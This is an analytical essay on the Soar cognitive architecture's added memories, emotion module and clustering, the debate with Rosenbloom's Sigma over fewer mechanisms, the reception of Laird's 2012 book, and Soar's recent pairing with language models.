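The Soar project's list of publications includes two works by Boggs from 2025, the article *Towards visual-symbolic integration in the Soar cognitive architecture* and the dissertation *Deliberate Visual-Symbolic Reasoning in a Cognitive Architecture*. In Soar, deliberate behaviour means selecting and applying operators, so the dissertation's title suggests that symbols still direct the visual processing.

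### Clustering and the source of new symbols

SVS can report that object 45 is to the left of object 65, but it does not create new categories of objects. In 2008, Laird complained that most cognitive architectures could use only the symbols their programmers had given them. His group had therefore added a clustering module to find regularities in perception and create a new symbol for each. The module drew on neuroscientist Richard Granger's research into circuits between the thalamus and the cortex, which appear to sort inputs into groups and then subgroups.

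The group used clustering to add new symbols to an agent's description of its situation, and Laird reported that this made reinforcement learning faster. But the method had no general version for every kind of perception, and in 2022 he still listed learning perceptual categories among the abilities Soar lacked. In *Toward Human-Like Representation Learning for Cognitive Architectures*, Jones and Lindes (2024) propose another way to learn concepts from sensor data. Perception and semantic memory would learn together without going through working memory, which would give symbolic working memory a smaller role than in Laird's design.

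### Emotion as a source of reward

The emotion module uses appraisal theory, a family of theories in which emotions come from a person's continual evaluation of their situation. Laird's group chose psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, whose dimensions include relevance (does this matter to my goals?), conduciveness (is it good or bad for them?), causality (who or what caused it?) and control (can I change it?). If a robot carrying a cup to the kitchen finds the door locked, the locked door is relevant to its goal and bad for it. Someone else caused the problem, and the robot's control over it depends on whether it has a key. Laird argued that an intelligent agent needs to make these evaluations anyway as it pursues its goals.

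Robert Marinier, Laird and Richard Lewis turned the theory into a computational model that distinguishes emotion, mood and feeling. An emotion comes from the agent's current appraisals. Emotions influence the agent's mood, and the two together determine its feeling. The same locked door can therefore produce a different feeling after a series of setbacks than after a series of successes.

Some appraisals are numbers and others are categories. The model combines them into a single intensity for the current feeling, which reinforcement learning uses as its reward. A robot in a maze might normally receive a reward only when it reaches the exit. The emotion module lets it evaluate its situation along the way, so it can start learning much earlier.

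Laird reported in 2008 that this "significantly speeds learning", citing an experiment by Marinier and himself, but he gave no figures and did not say which agents they had compared. The comparison matters because an agent that can judge whether a situation is good for its goals already has useful information. To show that emotion itself helps, the researchers would need to compare an agent that has emotion with one that receives the same information as an ordinary reward.

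Another question is whether emotion needs its own module. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella had implemented a similar theory in Soar in 2004 using only rules, without changing the architecture. Laird accepted that this was possible but objected that it treated Soar more as a programming language than as a theory of the mind, since everything important about emotion came from the rules. He also argued that emotions written as rules could not directly influence other parts of the architecture, such as memory, and he expected such influences to be essential.

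The second objection would be stronger if Laird's group had already made the module influence decisions and retrieval from long-term memory, but in 2008 those effects were still planned. The module did supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Gratch and Marsella's approach also fits Soar's original policy of trying existing mechanisms first.

The emotion module remained experimental. By 2008, each new component had run with the older parts of Soar, but no single system yet ran them all at once. In 2022, Laird rated Soar's use of emotion as "partial" and called for more work. He also acknowledged that artificial agents might not need real emotions and might only have to fake them when dealing with people.

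In 2024, Rosenbloom, Laird, Granger and three others presented *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*. The Common Model is an abstract specification for human-like cognitive architectures. It grew out of similarities between Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture that Rosenbloom developed. Extending it to emotion would apply Laird's side of the argument with Gratch and Marsella to human-like architectures in general.

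## The 2012 book's case for several memories, and its reception to 2026

Laird gave separate reasons for each new part of Soar, but the reasons follow a common pattern. Together they make a general argument for several memories and several ways of learning:

1. An agent with human-level abilities needs different kinds of knowledge, such as how to act, what is true, what has happened to it and what things look like.
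2. These kinds of knowledge come from different sources, take different forms and call for different methods of retrieval.
3. A mechanism that handles one kind well will handle some of the others badly.
4. The architecture therefore needs more than one mechanism.

The second premise is the easiest to support. In 2022, Laird compared Soar's memory and learning systems in much the same terms:

| System | Source of the knowledge | Form | Retrieval |
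|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Record of the rules that fired in a substate | Rules | Exact match to a rule's conditions |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward and existing preferences | Rules that create numeric preferences | Exact match to a rule's conditions |
| Semantic memory | Structures that exist in working memory | Graphs of linked symbols | Partial match, biased by activation |
| Episodic memory | Elements that occur together in working memory | Snapshots of working memory | Partial match, or a step to the next or previous episode |
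| Image memory (experimental) | Short-term image memory | Images | Deliberate recall, using a symbol that refers to the image |

Chunking and reinforcement learning differ only in the source of their knowledge, and Soar keeps the results of both in procedural memory. A new source of knowledge justified a new way of learning, but Laird's group added a new memory only where the knowledge also differed in form and in how it was retrieved.

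Laird has called architectures "prisoners of the tasks we study", which may help explain why Soar went without these memories for twenty years. A record of the past is much more useful to a robot that works in the same building for weeks than to a program that solves one puzzle and stops. The remark also applies to the redesign, since the group might have added other things if it had studied other tasks in the 2000s.

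One safeguard is to decide what an architecture must do before looking at any particular design. The second chapter of Laird's book starts with the characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, then sets out requirements for cognitive architectures, and the book later evaluates Soar against them. This helps to find gaps, although Laird both set the requirements and judged the result. Requirements that only describe what an agent should be able to do also cannot settle how many mechanisms an architecture needs. Laird drew this distinction himself in 2022, writing that constraints on an architecture's structure seem less fundamental than constraints on its function.

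The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is less secure than the second. Soar could already learn facts with a single memory by data chunking, the awkward technique that semantic memory replaced. Rosenbloom (2025), in his research memoir *In Search of Insight*, recalls data chunking as a surprising success because it needed no new mechanisms. A single memory can therefore work, and the objection is that it is too cumbersome.

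An agent that acts in real time needs fast memory. According to Laird, Soar keeps its decision cycle within the usual limit of about 50 milliseconds even when its procedural, semantic and episodic memories hold millions of items. This is good evidence that separate memories can be fast enough, but it leaves open whether a well-designed single memory would be too slow.

The argument also puts no obvious limit on the number of memories. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) addresses how an agent acquires the general knowledge in its semantic memory. It proposes adding another memory to Soar, which would collect similar experiences and derive general concepts from them, connecting episodic memory to semantic memory. The proposal is reasonable by the standards of the four premises, but they aren't enough to decide between it and Laird's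 working assumption in 2022 that an ability such as analogy comes from an agent's knowledge and needs no specialised support.

### An agent that uses several memories

In 2013, Laird and Shiwali Mohan presented *A Case Study of Knowledge Integration across Multiple Memories in Soar* at a symposium on integrated cognition organised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A journal version appeared in 2014. Mohan also worked on Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from a human instructor, usually in a single lesson.

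*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes how an agent of this kind divides the work of learning language. The spatial-visual system turns continuous perceptual data into symbols, such as r43 for a particular colour. Semantic memory links r43 to the word "red", and the agent can use the link in either direction, to find what a word in an instruction refers to or to name what it sees. Procedural memory contains the rules for processing words and talking to the instructor. When the instructor teaches a new verb, the agent learns how to carry out the action through chunking.

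Mohan's later work uses episodic memory. The agent recalls what happened, reasons about it and uses chunking to learn, from that one example, when to propose an operator and when to prefer it.

All this shows that several memories are useful and can work together, but a description of one working agent cannot show that an agent needs them. To test that, researchers could, for example, remove semantic memory, have the agent learn words by data chunking instead, and compare the two versions on how much they learned, how long they took and how much work they made for the programmer.

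Another of Laird's examples suggests that the memories can partly replace one another. To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions will do, and Soar agents have made such predictions using rules, facts, past episodes and mental imagery. Chunking can turn the results into rules in each case. Since none of the four is indispensable for prediction, an agent can use whatever knowledge it has.

### Rosenbloom and the case for fewer mechanisms

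Rosenbloom later took the opposite course with Sigma, an architecture that aims to produce many abilities from a few very general mechanisms, as Soar originally did. Sigma uses graphical models, which are networks of variables connected by functions that specify which combinations of values are possible or likely.

The same network in Sigma can behave like different kinds of memory. A connection works like a rule if information flows only from conditions to actions, and more like a stored fact if it flows both ways. With a two-way connection, an agent could get from "dog" to "barks" or from "barks" to "dog". Sigma therefore does not need a separate mechanism for each, and it can represent knowledge that falls between a rule and a fact. Soar has to pass such knowledge between memories through working memory.

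Rosenbloom describes a method that Newell called "listening to the architecture", in which researchers look to the existing design for a solution and for any changes the design needs. Data chunking came from this method. In a "much less satisfactory example", Rosenbloom has struggled for years to add chunking to Sigma and has never found quite enough guidance in the architecture. So Sigma's general mechanisms have not made it easy to reproduce Soar's greatest strength. This supports Laird's view that some jobs need their own mechanisms, although one researcher's difficulty with one design is far from proof.

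Laird has kept some of Soar's uniformity. Soar still uses a single decision cycle both for acting and for reasoning about its own reasoning, and Laird contrasts this with two other architectures, MIDCA and Clarion, which have separate modules for reasoning about reasoning. He and Rosenbloom disagree mainly about the memory and learning mechanisms that underlie deliberate thought.

An experiment might narrow the disagreement if Soar and Sigma agents started with the same knowledge, learned the same tasks and were scored on speed, accuracy and programming effort. Rosenbloom may not be the right person to run it, since he writes that feasible theorems and experiments often don't address the architectural issues he cares about.

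### Endorsements but no known reviews

The book seems to have received little attention from reviewers. Searches for reviews in *Computing Reviews*, *Choice*, *AISB Quarterly* and journals of AI and cognitive science found none, though one may exist.

The bookseller Powell's prints four comments under the heading "Review", but these are endorsements that the publisher used to promote the book. Anderson, whose ACT-R is Soar's main rival, called it a "must-read" for people interested in the grand goals of AI and cognitive science. Andrew Howes of the University of Birmingham thought it gave cognitive science a new opportunity to pursue integrated theories. Patrick Winston of MIT praised its discussion of how to judge architectures, and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University called Soar one of the field's "most interesting big bets". Praise from a rival carries some weight, but people don't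 write endorsements to list objections, so these comments can't replace reviews.

Twelve years after the book, informed outsiders still saw rules as central to Soar. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) compares Soar with Companion, an architecture that emphasises concepts and reasoning. The paper covers Soar's separate semantic and episodic memories but describes Soar as giving priority to procedural knowledge and learning skills. According to the paper, this emphasis lets researchers use Soar to make concrete claims about human performance while still running fast enough for practical use.

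*30th Soar workshop* is an outsider's report on a 2010 meeting, two years before the book. Mohan had tried several ways of using Soar's reinforcement learning to play the video game Infinite Mario. The outsider concluded that it is tricky to frame a realistically difficult problem in a form that the method can handle. This is one person's reaction to one talk, but it fits Laird's own concern about choosing the conditions of rules.

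None of these responses addresses the psychologists' 1995 complaint that too many details of Soar had no clear theoretical status. The redesign added more details open to that complaint, because each new memory had its own settings, such as how fast activation fades.

### Which additions lasted

The additions that Laird presented in 2008 had fared very differently by 2022:

| Addition | Position in 2022 |
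|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Standard |
| Episodic memory | Standard, with automatic recording |
| Semantic memory | Standard, but without automatic learning |
| Mental imagery | Standard as SVS, with long-term image memory still experimental |
| Emotion | Experimental, mainly as a source of reward |
| Clustering | No longer part of Soar, which has no general way to learn perceptual categories |

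Semantic memory has since changed little in this respect. According to Soar's manual, retrieving a fact creates a new copy in working memory, and changes to the copy do not affect the original. The stored fact changes only if the agent or a programmer gives an explicit command, which protects knowledge from accidental damage.

In the same 2022 paper, Laird rated Soar on a list of abilities, many of them from a list that Newell drew up in 1990. A "yes" means that Soar agents have the ability to a significant extent. "Partial" means that some agents have shown aspects of it, and "no" means that none has. Laird gave 8 yeses, 5 partials and 2 noes. (The paper refers to 16 items, but its numbering skips one, so there are 15.)

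Soar got a "yes" for flexible behaviour, pursuing goals, operating in real time, coping with rich environments, reasoning with symbols, reasoning with images and space, using diverse kinds of knowledge, and reasoning about the past and future. The last three owe a lot to the redesign. Soar got a "partial" for language, learning, living in a social community, reasoning about its own reasoning, and emotion, and a "no" for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge.

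The rating for learning is the most surprising. Newell had given Soar a yes in 1990, when chunking was its only learning mechanism. Laird lowered the rating to partial, even though Soar had since gained reinforcement learning and episodic memory. Soar fell short of his stricter standard because developers have to design an agent with learning in mind, and because some kinds of automatic learning were still missing, including learning to predict how the environment will behave.

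Laird also doubted whether some of the yeses were deserved. An ability demonstrated in several agents may still be too narrow for everything a general agent might face, and he acknowledged that a stricter judge would mark many of the items as partial.

He most missed the ability of an agent to "bootstrap" itself, meaning to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become competent at a wide range of tasks. Rosie had learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including Sudoku and river-crossing problems, but it needed close human guidance to make much progress and could not learn new abstract concepts or operators on its own. Steven Jones, another Michigan researcher, was working on part of this problem with an agent that uses past episodes to learn what actions do. The agent saves the results in semantic memory, and chunking turns them into rules.

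This seriously limits the argument for several memories. Even if an agent needs all of them, they only give it places to put knowledge, which it still has to acquire. Laird left open whether Soar lacked common sense because nobody had supplied enough of it, because its memories could not represent it properly, or because its learning mechanisms could not acquire it.

Language models can supply some of what is missing. Laird's group used GPT-3, alongside human instruction and the robot's own experience, to help a simulated office robot learn new tasks. Soar's list of publications also includes a 2024 paper on improving the knowledge that agents extract from such models. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), the language model provides general and common-sense knowledge, while a Soar agent controls the robot and learns about its particular situation.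 Current models also weaken the claim that one mechanism must handle some kinds of knowledge badly, because a single network can learn a vast number of facts and skills through the same training. They give more support to keeping a separate record of experience. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) says that memory turns language models into persistent agents, and notes that a tutoring agent without it cannot build on what a student already knows. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) divides the memory of such agents into knowledge and experience, which resembles Soar's division between semantic and episodic memory. However, it groups established procedures with facts, while Soar separates them. It also takes human memory as its model, as Laird did, so the resemblance does not independently confirm his design.
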